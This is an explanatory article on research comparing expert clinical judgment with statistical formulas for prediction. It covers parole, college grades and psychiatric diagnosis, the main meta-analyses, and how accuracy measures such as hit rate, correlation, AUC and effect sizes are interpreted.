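# Clinical versus statistical prediction: how well experts and simple formulas predict

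## What is compared when a person is compared with a formula

Clinical versus statistical prediction is a field of research, mostly within psychology, that compares two ways of predicting how a case will turn out. An expert can study the information and form an opinion, or someone can apply a fixed rule to the same information. Researchers have compared the two on parole violation, college grades, psychiatric diagnosis, cancer survival, the bankruptcy of firms and many other outcomes. The field takes its name from a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, who counted between 16 and 20 such studies and found that the expert predicted better in one. Meehl was thinking mainly of clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, but "clinical" in this literature covers anyone who judges a case by thinking it over, including loan officers and admissions committees.

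Parole is one of the oldest examples. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, a member of the state parole board interviewed prisoners nearing the end of their minimum sentences. The member spent 5 to 10 minutes reading each prisoner's case file, which contained the offense, the prior record, a social history, reports on conduct and work in prison, and recommendations from the prison staff and a case analyst. After the interview, the member recommended for or against release and rated the prisoner on factors such as the risk of future crime.

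Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, gathered data on 1,035 of these cases and followed 838 released prisoners for a year. About a quarter failed, for example by absconding or facing a new criminal charge. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that none of the interviewers' ratings correlated with failure above .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts (the type of offense, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the last year) correlated .22 with failure, which is still weak. Among parolees convicted of a new offense, the interviewer's rating of "assaultive potential" did correlate .27 with the seriousness of the crime, but a plain yes or no on past heroin use correlated .45. The comparison is also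 a little unfair to the interviewers, because the prisoners they rated worst were the most likely to stay in prison, where those ratings could not be tested.

A parole authority can turn a formula of this kind into a table of points. The U.S. Parole Commission (2002), which handles federal prisoners, describes its "salient factor score" as an actuarial device based on six items of criminal history, such as the number of prior convictions and the age at the current offense. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) count 8 to 10 points as a very good prognosis and 3 or fewer as a poor one. For an offense in the fifth of eight severity categories, the customary time in prison is 24 to 36 months with a very good prognosis and 60 to 72 months with a poor one. The guidelines also permit an override, in which a person replaces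 the formula's answer in a particular case: "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid."

The board member practices clinical judgment, which means combining information in the head without a fixed rule. The points table is a form of mechanical prediction, in which anyone who enters the same data gets the same answer. Statistical prediction, which many authors call actuarial, is mechanical prediction with a rule derived from the recorded outcomes of past cases. Many mechanical rules are not statistical. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit, where eligibility depends on fixed thresholds of income and expenses and involves no forecast.

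### Collecting information and combining it

A parole interviewer gathers information, by asking questions and watching how the prisoner answers, and also weighs that information to make a forecast. Meehl's question concerns only the weighing. The debate is not about test scores against human impressions, because a person or a formula can use either. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) allows a formula to include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", as long as a rule combines the information. Similarly, people often interpret test scores using their own judgment, as when a psychologist looks over a personality profile and reaches a diagnosis.

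In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which had until recently been untreatable, Hillel Einhorn had pathologists rate patients' biopsy slides on nine features and then give an overall rating of severity. As Dawes and colleagues summarize the results, the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula combining the nine ratings had a modest but significant one. So the pathologists could see features that mattered for survival, but they combined them poorly. Observing and combining are not always this easy to separate. Dawes and colleagues concede that an expert's sense of the whole pattern could count as one more input for the formula or as an act of combining, and that almost every input involves some human coding. Jack Sawyer had already classified the studies by the same distinction in 1966.

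### Meehl's conditions

Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a small set of possible outcomes, such as whether a person will violate parole. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Both sides must also work from the same fixed body of data. Researchers have often broken this rule, usually by giving the person more information. The Pennsylvania interviewers, for example, met the prisoner, while the formula used only three recorded facts. The result is easy to interpret if the formula wins, since it had less information. But if the person wins, the study can't establish whether the person combined the data better or had better information. Dawes and colleagues looked for studies in which the formula had all the clinician's information and more, and found none.

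Finally, success is counted over many cases, and Recht argues that this largely decides the outcome of the comparison. Suppose that 100 prisoners have files that agree on every recorded item, and that 30 of them will violate parole. Anyone who works only from those items has to give all 100 the same answer, and the best answer is "no violation", which is right 70 times. If the task is instead to state a probability, and the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (the Brier score), the best answer for each prisoner is 30%. The best forecast depends only on the rate in the group and the scoring method, and statistical rules are designed to estimate such rates. Recht concludes that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition".

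That seems slightly too strong. The argument describes the best possible rule for someone who already knows the outcomes. A real formula has to estimate the 30% from earlier prisoners, who may have been different, and an experienced board member may also have a fair idea of the rate. Finding out who comes closer requires checking both against actual outcomes.

The reliance on group rates also made people angry. Gordon Allport, a psychologist of personality, wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that the delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, for reasons in his own life. In 1952 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered critics of statistics in medicine who claimed that every patient is unique. Hill pointed out that doctors choose treatments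 by what happened to their earlier patients, so if uniqueness ruled out statistics, it would rule out clinical experience too.

Grove and Meehl argue that odds matter even for a single event. A captive forced to play Russian roulette would care whether the revolver held one live round or five, even though he would pull the trigger only once. They acknowledge that it is difficult to decide which group's rate to use, because any person belongs to many groups with different rates.

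### Measuring accuracy

A predictor, or cue, is a piece of information used to make a prediction, such as the number of past convictions. The criterion is the outcome to be predicted, together with the record researchers use to check the predictions. The record rarely captures exactly what one cares about. In Pennsylvania, the criterion was failure as the board recorded it, which included technical violations of parole but not undetected crimes.

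The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, about 25% in the Pennsylvania study. The hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out correct, and it means very little without the base rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 parolees will reoffend. Someone who predicts that nobody will reoffend is right 90% of the time but gives the parole office no way to tell the parolees apart. Suppose an officer instead names 15 people as likely to reoffend, and 6 of them do. The officer has raised 9 false alarms and missed 4 reoffenders, so the hit rate is only 87%. But an office with 15 places in a supervision program would much rather have the officer's list, because it includes 6 of the 10 reoffenders.

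Correlation avoids part of this problem, because a forecaster gets no credit for making the same prediction every time. It measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 25 of 100 parolees will fail, a forecaster who marks 25 at random as high risk would catch about 6 of the failures. A forecaster whose predictions had a correlation of .06 with the outcomes would catch about 7, and one with a correlation of .20 would catch 10. The gap between the Pennsylvania interviewers and the three-fact formula was roughly the difference between these two correlations.

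Many later studies report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome was ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people who reoffended had risk scores of 7 and 4, and three who did not had scores of 5, 3 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except the 4 against the 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not measure whether the stated probabilities are right. A tool could double every risk estimate and keep the same AUC.

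To pool studies that used different measures, researchers convert each result to an effect size, the difference in accuracy between two methods on a common scale. On the scale that Grove and Meehl use, 0 means equal accuracy and a positive number favors the formula. An effect size of 0.1 corresponds to hit rates of 50% for the clinician and 60% for the formula, or to correlations of .50 and .57. Near the extremes, smaller differences in hit rate or correlation produce the same effect size. For example, hit rates of 90% and about 95% also differ by 0.1, which makes some sense because the increase halves the number of errors.

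### Scoring one applicant

The formulas in this literature are mostly very simple. Imagine a college that wants to predict first-year grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, from an applicant's percentile rank in high school and score on an aptitude test. (Theodore Sarbin used the same two predictors in an early study at Minnesota.) The college takes its records of past students and runs a regression, a procedure that finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on those records. Suppose the result is:

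predicted grade = 0.20 + (0.02 × high school rank) + (0.02 × test score)

For an applicant with a rank of 85 and a test score of 45, the formula gives 0.20 + 1.70 + 0.90 = 2.80. An admissions officer who looks at the same two numbers and thinks "good worker, tests badly, probably a 3" is practicing clinical judgment.

Unit weighting requires no fitting. The college measures each predictor's distance from the average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread around the average). It then adds the distances with equal weight, reversing the sign of any predictor expected to go with lower grades. Suppose past students had an average rank of 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and an average test score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The applicant is then one standard deviation above average on rank and half of one below on the test, for a total of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.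 This total can be used to rank applicants, but it isn't a predicted grade. The two methods can rank close cases differently. A second applicant with a rank of 70 and a test score of 58 has a unit-weight total of +0.8, ahead of the first, but the regression gives 2.76, which puts the second applicant just behind.

Regression fits its weights to the cases at hand, including their chance patterns, so a formula built this way looks more accurate on those cases than it will be on new ones. Unit weights avoid this problem. Cross-validation, which means testing a formula on cases that nobody used to build it, removes the overestimate, and Dawes and colleagues list protection against this error among Meehl's most important ground rules. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage from the 1954 book about an index built from skilled readers' ratings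 of interviews. The index correlated .62 with the outcome in the original cases and .52 in 47 new ones.

When there are no new cases to test a formula on, a correction can estimate how much its correlation would drop. Dawes and colleagues describe a version that takes the squared correlation expected by chance alone, k/(n − 1) for k predictors and n cases, subtracts it from the observed squared correlation, and divides the result by 1 minus the same amount. If the three-fact formula was fitted to all 838 of the released Pennsylvania prisoners, the squared correlation expected by chance is 3/837, or about .004, and the correlation of .22 drops only to .21. But the correction assumes that the researchers settled on those three facts in advance. Carroll and colleagues had coded more than 100 variables from the files, and if they chose the three because they happened to predict well, the true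 loss would be larger. Earlier studies give the formula some support, because they had predicted parole violation with a correlation of about .30, using mainly the prior record.

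## The first comparisons: parole, college grades and psychiatric diagnosis

The earliest test Grove and Meehl know of that compared a formula with expert judgment in forecasting behavior comes from Illinois. In 1926, prisoners escaping from a state prison killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the warden's office found letters showing that officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The governor then appointed a commission to study the parole system (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). In the commission's 1928 report, one of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, compared a simple points score with the opinions of prison psychiatrists.

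### Parole in Illinois

Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three institutions, to classify the men by 21 factors such as type of offense, age and previous work. For each factor, he compared the rate of parole violation in each category with the average for the institution. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, gives work records at Joliet prison as an example. There, 28.4% of all parolees violated parole. The rate was 44.4% among men who had never worked, 30.3% among casual workers, 24.3% among irregular workers and 12.2% among regular workers. Irregular and regular workers therefore got one point each, and the others got none. A man's score was his total over the 21 factors. One of the 68 Joliet men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with four or fewer.

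The points were added up mechanically, but some of the factors were opinions. Stevenson and Cox note that these included a psychiatric classification of the man's personality and his "social type", with categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and gangster. Vold objected that one man could belong to several of these types, and that another researcher would probably not have sorted the same 1,000 men the same way.

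Meehl's 1954 book and Recht both mention two psychiatrists, although Grove and Meehl count three. The psychiatrists could judge a prisoner likely or unlikely to violate parole, or say they were uncertain. Each definite answer has its own hit rate, because someone who is good at picking out men who will keep parole may be bad at picking out violators.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
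|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess score, success if 7 or more points | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess score, success if 10 or more points | 86% | 51% |

Meehl used the figures in the third row and conceded that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success. Recht uses those in the fourth. Both pairs of figures are derived from the same Joliet table and differ only in how many points a man needs to be classed as a likely success. With Recht's higher cutoff, the score does at least as well as each psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction, so the psychiatrists' small lead depends on the choice of cutoff. The psychiatrists also had an advantage because they could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, whereas the score produced a prediction for every man. Burgess did not report how often they answered "uncertain".

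Neither side did very well, though. About 71.5% of the Joliet men completed parole, so predicting success for every man would have been right 71.5% of the time. The Burgess score was right 76% of the time with a cutoff of seven points and 72% with a cutoff of ten. It was much more useful for finding the few men at the extremes. Of the men the first psychiatrist expected to violate parole, 30% did so, hardly more than the rate for all Joliet parolees.

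Burgess did not test the score on new men. Grove and Meehl see little harm in this, because they believe experts had decided in advance which factors were favorable. But Vold and Schuessler (1955) explain in *Parole Prediction* that Burgess awarded points according to the violation rates of the same men he then scored, so the table must look somewhat more accurate than it was. The error is probably modest, since Burgess had a large sample and did not fit any weights.

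In 1931 Vold wrote that nobody had yet tried the method in practice. Illinois began using it two years later. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) describes a table for Joliet with nine groups of men, whose violation rates range from 1.5% to 76%. This table matches the 1928 table.

The later tests that Schuessler reviews were discouraging. One researcher built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners and applied it to 2,838 men who left prison in the following six months. The violation rate changed steadily with the score in the first group but erratically in the second. In Illinois, 1,108 men who went on parole in 1939 and 1940 violated less often than an enlarged table from 1938 had predicted, by about 13% on average. The rates had fallen at all levels of the score, so the table could still have ranked the men usefully even though its probabilities were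 wrong. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin found the same problem in a study of 8,013 Illinois parolees and proposed revising the table every year.

Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan also examined 22 published tables. On average, using a table led to 16% fewer errors than making the same prediction for everyone. The original Joliet table is typical, reducing the errors from 285 to 243, or by 15%, with a cutoff of seven points.

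In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several inmates to judge the parole prospects of 150 prisoners they knew, on the theory that they would know important things the files left out. The inmates' judgments correlated only moderately with one another, between .34 and .62. Ohlin and a colleague later compared the inmates' judgments with what happened to 110 of the men. The judgments were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much better than predicting from the overall rate.

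### College grades

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades did test its formula on new cases. The formula was a regression on high school rank and an aptitude test score, with weights from an earlier group of students. Sarbin applied it to 162 freshmen who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's rank and score into the equation to predict the student's average grade at the end of the first quarter.

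Five counselors at the university, four of whom had doctorates, made the human predictions. They had the same two numbers as the clerk, plus further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, notes from a preliminary interview and an eight-page form that the student filled out. A counselor also interviewed each student before classes began, then predicted the student's grades on an eight-point scale.

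For the 89 women, the counselors' predictions correlated .69 with actual grades and the formula's correlated .70. For the 73 men, the correlations were .35 and .45. Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant, but in a passage of his 1954 book that Pollock reproduces, Meehl reported no significant difference between the methods. His earlier reading seems safer, because with 73 students each correlation is uncertain by about .1 in either direction. Either way, the counselors predicted no better than the formula, even though they had an interview and a thick file for each student.

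Melton's larger study gave a clearer result. Fourteen counselors, all graduate students, predicted the first-year grades of 543 freshmen immediately after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour. Their average error was significantly larger than that of a two-variable formula. Eleven counselors did worse than the formula and three did better, but none of those three significantly. The counselors also tended to expect higher grades than the students got. This optimism could explain part of their disadvantage, since it increases the average error but would not have lowered a correlation like Sarbin's.

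At Harvard in 1936, Henry Chauncey compared a formula's predictions of freshman grades with those of three members of the freshman dean's office, who also read letters of recommendation and the students' reasons for coming to Harvard. All four sets of predictions correlated in the .60s with the grades of 100 freshmen. One staff member did better than the formula, which came second, but a sample of 100 is too small to tell whether this was skill or luck.

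### Shock therapy for schizophrenia

The psychiatrists in a 1941 study by Wittman did much worse. Wittman made a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using their social histories and psychiatric examinations. The items ranged from fairly objective ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, using earlier studies as a guide. The psychiatric staff gave their prognosis at a conference before the treatment, and staff rated the outcome at a meeting afterward on five levels, from remission to unimproved.

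The scale was correct for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists were correct for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was correct about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been correct 41% of the time, so the psychiatrists did only slightly better than that.

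Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier opinions influenced their ratings of the outcome, a problem called criterion contamination. A doctor who expected a patient to recover might have been quicker to see a recovery, so the psychiatrists' true hit rate may have been even lower. The scale's 81% is also suspect, since it is far better than anything Burgess or his successors achieved. Items such as the patient's erotic character were so vague that a rater who already knew how the patient had fared could easily have biased the ratings, and Grove and Meehl do not mention any precaution against this.

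### Meehl's count

The evidence Meehl assembled in 1954 included all of these studies except the one on inmates' hunches. He found the formula "approximately equal or superior" in all but one study, so his count includes ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor because a formula usually costs less. The lower cost is a good reason for a college to replace its counselors with a clerk. But in a comparison of accuracy alone, Sarbin's result for women should count as a tie, and Chauncey's probably should too.

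The only result in favor of the clinicians came from a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, who relied on chi-squares. A chi-square measures how far counts depart from what chance would produce, and a large value suggests that a difference is real. Grove and Meehl, citing a 1955 paper by McNemar, write that the values in this study were too large. This made the clinicians' lead less reliable than it had seemed, so Grove and Meehl rescore the study as a tie. The clinicians then have no wins in about 20 studies, though a single win would also have been weak evidence for them.

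Meehl was more cautious in 1954 than his reputation suggests. He thought it was too early to generalize as strongly as Sarbin had. Almost all the studies predicted success in school or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some researchers had tested a regression on the same cases they used to fit it, which favored the formula. But eight of the 15 studies that combined several predictors used weights chosen by judgment or another crude method, so better formulas were possible.

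Meehl also complained that the clinician in these studies was "a shadowy figure". Researchers often said little about the clinicians' training, and Meehl saw no reason to take the guesses of "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as a fair sample of clinical skill. Only five studies scored each clinician separately, and an average could hide a few people who consistently beat the formula. But picking out the top scorer afterwards doesn't show that this person is more skilled, because even among equally good people one will come first by luck, as may have happened with the Harvard deans. Researchers would have to follow clinicians over time to find out whether some are really better.

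### Psychosis or neurosis

Meehl thought skilled clinicians might beat simple formulas at interpreting the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that scores a person on a number of scales. Psychologists used the pattern of scores, called a profile, to help distinguish psychosis, in which a patient loses touch with reality, from neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety and obsessions. In 1956 Meehl predicted that the relationship between profile and diagnosis would be strongly "configural", meaning that the significance of one score would depend on the others. A formula that only added and subtracted scores would miss this, but an experienced clinician might not.

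Goldberg (1965), in *Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs*, tested this idea on the profiles of 861 patients. The rule that came out of this work uses five scales:

index = L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures a tendency to present oneself too favorably. Pa stands for paranoia, Sc for schizophrenia, Hy for hysteria and Pt for psychasthenia (roughly, anxiety and obsessiveness). Each scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the general population. An index of 45 or more means psychosis, and a lower one means neurosis.

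A patient might score 47 on L, 60 on Pa, 70 on Sc, 72 on Hy and 78 on Pt. The first three scores add up to 177 and the last two to 150, so the index is 27 and the rule classifies the patient as neurotic. A psychologist might have worried about the schizophrenia score, which is two standard deviations above average, but the even higher scores for hysteria and anxiety outweigh it in the rule. The rule only makes sense for patients who are known to have either neurosis or psychosis. A healthy person with a score of 50 on every scale would have an index of 50, which is on the psychotic side.

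The rule was right for 70% of the patients. The 29 judges, who included experienced clinical psychologists and trainees, averaged about 62%, and the best reached 67%. This comparison addressed several of Meehl's complaints about the earlier work, because the sample was large, the judges had the same scores as the rule, and Goldberg reported each judge's results. Dawes and colleagues report that in a later study by Goldberg, experts who were given the rule were still less accurate than the rule alone.

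The judges may have found the right kind of pattern but applied it inconsistently. If so, a more complex formula should have beaten the simple one. Gray (2013), in *The search for configural relationships in personality assessment*, reproduces Goldberg's 1969 summary of ten years of attempts to find one. Researchers had tried profile types, regressions in which one scale changed the weight of another, and an early learning algorithm called the Perceptron. On new cases, none of these methods improved on a simple linear function, and neither did the clinical experts. Meehl's guess about the MMPI, which had favored the clinicians, was wrong. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, then asked when a formula fitted to a clinician's own judgments would predict better than the clinician.

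The judges in the 1965 study never met the patients. This is a strength in a test of how well people combine a fixed set of scores, but psychologists don't normally make diagnoses this way, and the psychologist Robert Holt argued that such comparisons did not give clinicians a fair chance. The outcome was also harder to establish than in Burgess's study, where a man either had a recorded violation or did not. No laboratory test could settle whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic, so the "correct" answer was a diagnosis made by other clinicians. The 70% is therefore a rate of agreement with those clinicians, who may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as the rule's errors.

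## What the meta-analyses found

Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons, and for decades reviewers summed them up by counting significant results. Grove and Meehl reported that the formula was significantly better in about three fifths of the studies and that the two methods were about equal in the rest. In 1986 Meehl claimed that no other controversy in social science had such varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction" (quoted in Recht).

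Such counts depend heavily on sample size. If a formula is right 10 percentage points more often than a clinician, the difference will usually be statistically significant in a study of 1,000 cases but usually not in a study of 50. In a meta-analysis, researchers record the size of the difference in every study, significant or not, and analyze the results together.

### How Grove and colleagues compared the studies

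*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the broadest meta-analysis. They found 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that predicted human behavior or health and tested at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. The judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a cutoff on one predictor to early artificial intelligence programs.

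In their 1996 summary, Grove and Meehl explain the rules for excluding studies. Both methods had to predict outcomes for the same individuals, since otherwise one might have had easier cases. For the same reason, the researchers excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists could, while the formula had to judge them all. If clinicians used "maybe" to mean a middling level of confidence, the researchers kept the study and scored the answers as 1, 2 and 3.

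The clinician and the formula also had to have the same information, or one had to have all of the other's information plus more. The clinician had more in most of the studies, and the formula never did. Finally, a study had to report accuracy in numbers, so studies that said only that the methods "did not differ significantly" were excluded. This probably removed some ties, so ties may be slightly more common than the published figures suggest.

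The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons because many researchers tested several formulas or several groups of judges. Goldberg's study of MMPI profiles included so many formulas that it would have dominated a simple average. Grove and colleagues therefore represented each study by its median difference.

To put hit rates on a common scale, they used the arcsine transformation. The effect size is

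arcsin √(formula's hit rate) − arcsin √(clinician's hit rate)

For hit rates of 60% and 50%, this is 0.886 − 0.785, or about 0.10. For correlations they used Fisher's z, which is ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. Correlations of .57 and .50 become 0.648 and 0.549, also a difference of about 0.10. With both transformations, the margin of error depends mainly on the number of cases and hardly at all on how accurate the predictions were.

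Grove and colleagues counted a study as favoring one method if the difference was at least 0.1, a cutoff that Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. For clinicians with hit rates between 50% and 70%, that is a gap of nine or ten percentage points. Recht describes the cutoff as about five points, which is right only for clinicians who are correct about 90% of the time. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the ties. A study in which the formula was right 58% of the time and the clinicians 50% counts as a tie, although many employers or parole boards would be glad to have the extra eight points.

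### The result for 136 studies

By this standard, 63 studies favored the formula, 65 found the two roughly equal and 8 (just under 6%) favored the clinician. (The 1996 summary has 64, 64 and 8.) Meehl slightly understated the clinicians' share as "not more than 5 percent" in a 1996 preface, which Pollock reproduces.

If the two methods were equally good, the 71 studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly. A split as uneven as 63 to 8 would then occur by chance less than once in a billion times. Selective publication seems unlikely to explain much of the imbalance, because after 1954 a clear win for the clinicians would have been the more surprising result and probably easy to publish.

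The average effect size was 0.12. If a clinician is right 50% of the time, this means a formula would be right 62% of the time, and if a clinician is right 80% of the time, a formula would be right 89% of the time. Grove and colleagues summarize the advantage as "about 10%", which is best read as percentage points, because a 10% relative improvement on a hit rate of 50% would reach only 55% rather than 62%.

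People who cite this meta-analysis sometimes say that formulas are about 10% more accurate and sometimes that they are usually equal or better. Both descriptions fit the 136 results. The formula won in 63 studies, just under half, and the median study was a tie in which the formula's lead in effect size was less than 0.1. The average lead was larger because, as Recht notes, when the formula did better it was often far better. The largest effect size was 0.74, the difference between a correlation of 0 and one of .63. Someone choosing a method for a new task should expect a small advantage for the formula, with a fair chance of a large one and a small chance of a loss.

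Depending on the method of analysis Grove and colleagues used, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. Even the lowest figure for the formula is about twice the highest figure for the clinician.

### Experience, interviews and extra information

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians beat the formula, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common and were not concentrated in one field or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. This is plausible, but eight studies are too few to reveal a pattern unless it is very strong. There may still be fields in which clinicians predict better than formulas, though these studies don't identify any.

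The judges' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. The kind of formula mattered more. Formulas with fitted weights, such as regressions, did best. Plain sums of raw scores did less well, partly because the predictor with the largest spread has the most influence on the total. In the admissions example above, high school rank had a standard deviation of 15 and the test had one of 10, so adding the raw scores would have given rank 1.5 times as much weight as the test.

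Formulas in which one predictor changes the meaning of another also had a larger lead, but almost entirely because of Goldberg's study. Without it, their lead was only about two percentage points.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview. Many people would expect the opposite, since a skilled clinician seems to have the most to gain from an interview. One explanation is that vivid impressions from an interview distract clinicians from duller but more useful facts, such as prior convictions. But the finding compares different studies, and those with interviews may also have involved different kinds of patients or outcomes. To test whether interviews make predictions worse, researchers would need two groups of clinicians to predict the same cases, one using the file alone and the other using the file and an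 interview.

The clinicians' extra information also affects how to interpret the ties. If a clinician with an interview and a dozen test scores only matched a formula with two predictors, the clinician probably combined the information less well than the formula did, or else the extra information was worthless. Grove and Meehl think the extra information helps explain why clinicians tied with the formulas in so many studies.

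### Weaknesses in the analysis

The 2000 meta-analysis had some statistical flaws. Grove and colleagues treated the clinician's and the formula's predictions as if they came from separate groups, although both judged the same cases. Suppose the clinician is right in 60 of 100 cases and the formula in 70. If these were two separate groups of 100 people, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 6.7 points, and chance could easily explain it. Now suppose they were the same 100 people, and the two methods were both right or both wrong in 80 cases. In the other 20, the formula alone was right 15 times and the clinician alone 5 times. The standard error is then only about 4.4 points, so the formula's lead is much more convincing.

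The mistake therefore made the formula's advantage look less certain than it was. It may also have hidden conditions that favor one method, because researchers who overestimate how much results vary by chance may dismiss real differences between studies as noise. This is another reason to be careful with the finding that the type of task made no difference.

A single person coded most of the studies. Coding involves judgment, for instance about what information the clinicians had, and a second coder would have shown how often two readers disagreed.

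The averages for different fields contain a more obvious error. Grove and colleagues list an average effect size of 0.89 for forensic predictions and 0.82 for medical ones. Neither can be right, because no single study exceeded 0.74. On hit rates, even a perfect formula compared with a clinician who is right half the time would have an effect size of only 0.79. A missing zero after the decimal point would explain both figures, which would then be 0.089 and 0.082. If so, the formula's average lead in forensic and medical predictions was smaller than usual, rather than enormous as the printed figures suggest. The overall count of 63, 65 and 8 does not depend on these averages.

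### Mental health practitioners

A second meta-analysis, published by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered only predictions that mental health practitioners make. They searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies, which yielded 92 effect sizes. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In a stricter selection of studies, with 48 effect sizes, using statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%.

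Recht reports that 52% of those 48 results favored the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favored the clinician. Grove and colleagues found a similar pattern, although clinicians won a little more often here. The two meta-analyses are not fully independent, because both drew on the same decades of psychological research. Their agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on one team's choice of studies or methods.

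The meta-analyses differ on whether the formula's advantage depends on the circumstances. Grove and colleagues found that it was about the same across tasks and judges. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that it varied with the type of prediction, the setting the data came from, the kind of formula and the amount of information each side had, so they advised counseling psychologists on when to use a formula and when to rely on their own judgment. The disagreement may be partly about standards, because the size of the advantage can vary between tasks even if the formula does better in nearly all of them.

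The 13% is a relative improvement. A clinician who is right 47% of the time would become 13% more accurate by being right 53% of the time, a gain of only six percentage points.

The combined result of this research is often quoted as "d = 0.12". Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give this figure for a survey of psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, a description that fits the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. Grove and colleagues did find an average of 0.12, but on the transformed scale described above. Cohen's d is a different measure, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If each correct prediction scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 when roughly half the predictions are correct. The 12-point gap between 50% and 62% then gives a d of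 about 0.24, twice the quoted value.

A true d of 0.12 would mean a gap of about six points, such as 47% against 53%. The higher figure is about 13% above the lower, which matches the improvement Ægisdóttir and colleagues report, so the label d fits their result better. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but reading Grove and colleagues' 0.12 as a d underestimates the formula's advantage by half.

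### Hiring and admissions

A third meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), compared how well the two methods predict success at work and in education. It is much smaller, with 25 samples from 17 studies, but has stricter rules. The formula could not use information that the expert lacked. Kuncel and colleagues also rejected formulas whose developers had picked the predictors by looking at the outcomes of the people the formula was tested on. At least two members of the team checked the coding of every study.

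Many of the samples came from assessment centers, where job candidates take tests and perform exercises while trained assessors watch. The assessors then give each candidate an overall rating, often after a group discussion. The formula combines the scores from the tests and exercises. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the formula used.

The formula had the higher correlation with the outcome in 24 of the 25 samples. But many of the formulas were regressions tested on the same cases used to build them. In one sample, Huck's study of 35 Black women, the regression correlated .78 with job performance and the assessors' rating correlated .35. With so few people and, say, ten predictors, chance alone would produce an average squared correlation of 10/34, equivalent to a correlation of about .54.

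Kuncel and colleagues dealt with this by making two estimates. The first is the correlation that the best possible weights would achieve in the whole population. The second is the correlation that the weights from the original sample would achieve with new applicants. An organization that keeps collecting data and refining its weights should end up somewhere between the two.

| Outcome | Samples | Expert | Formula, best possible weights | Formula, new applicants |
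|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

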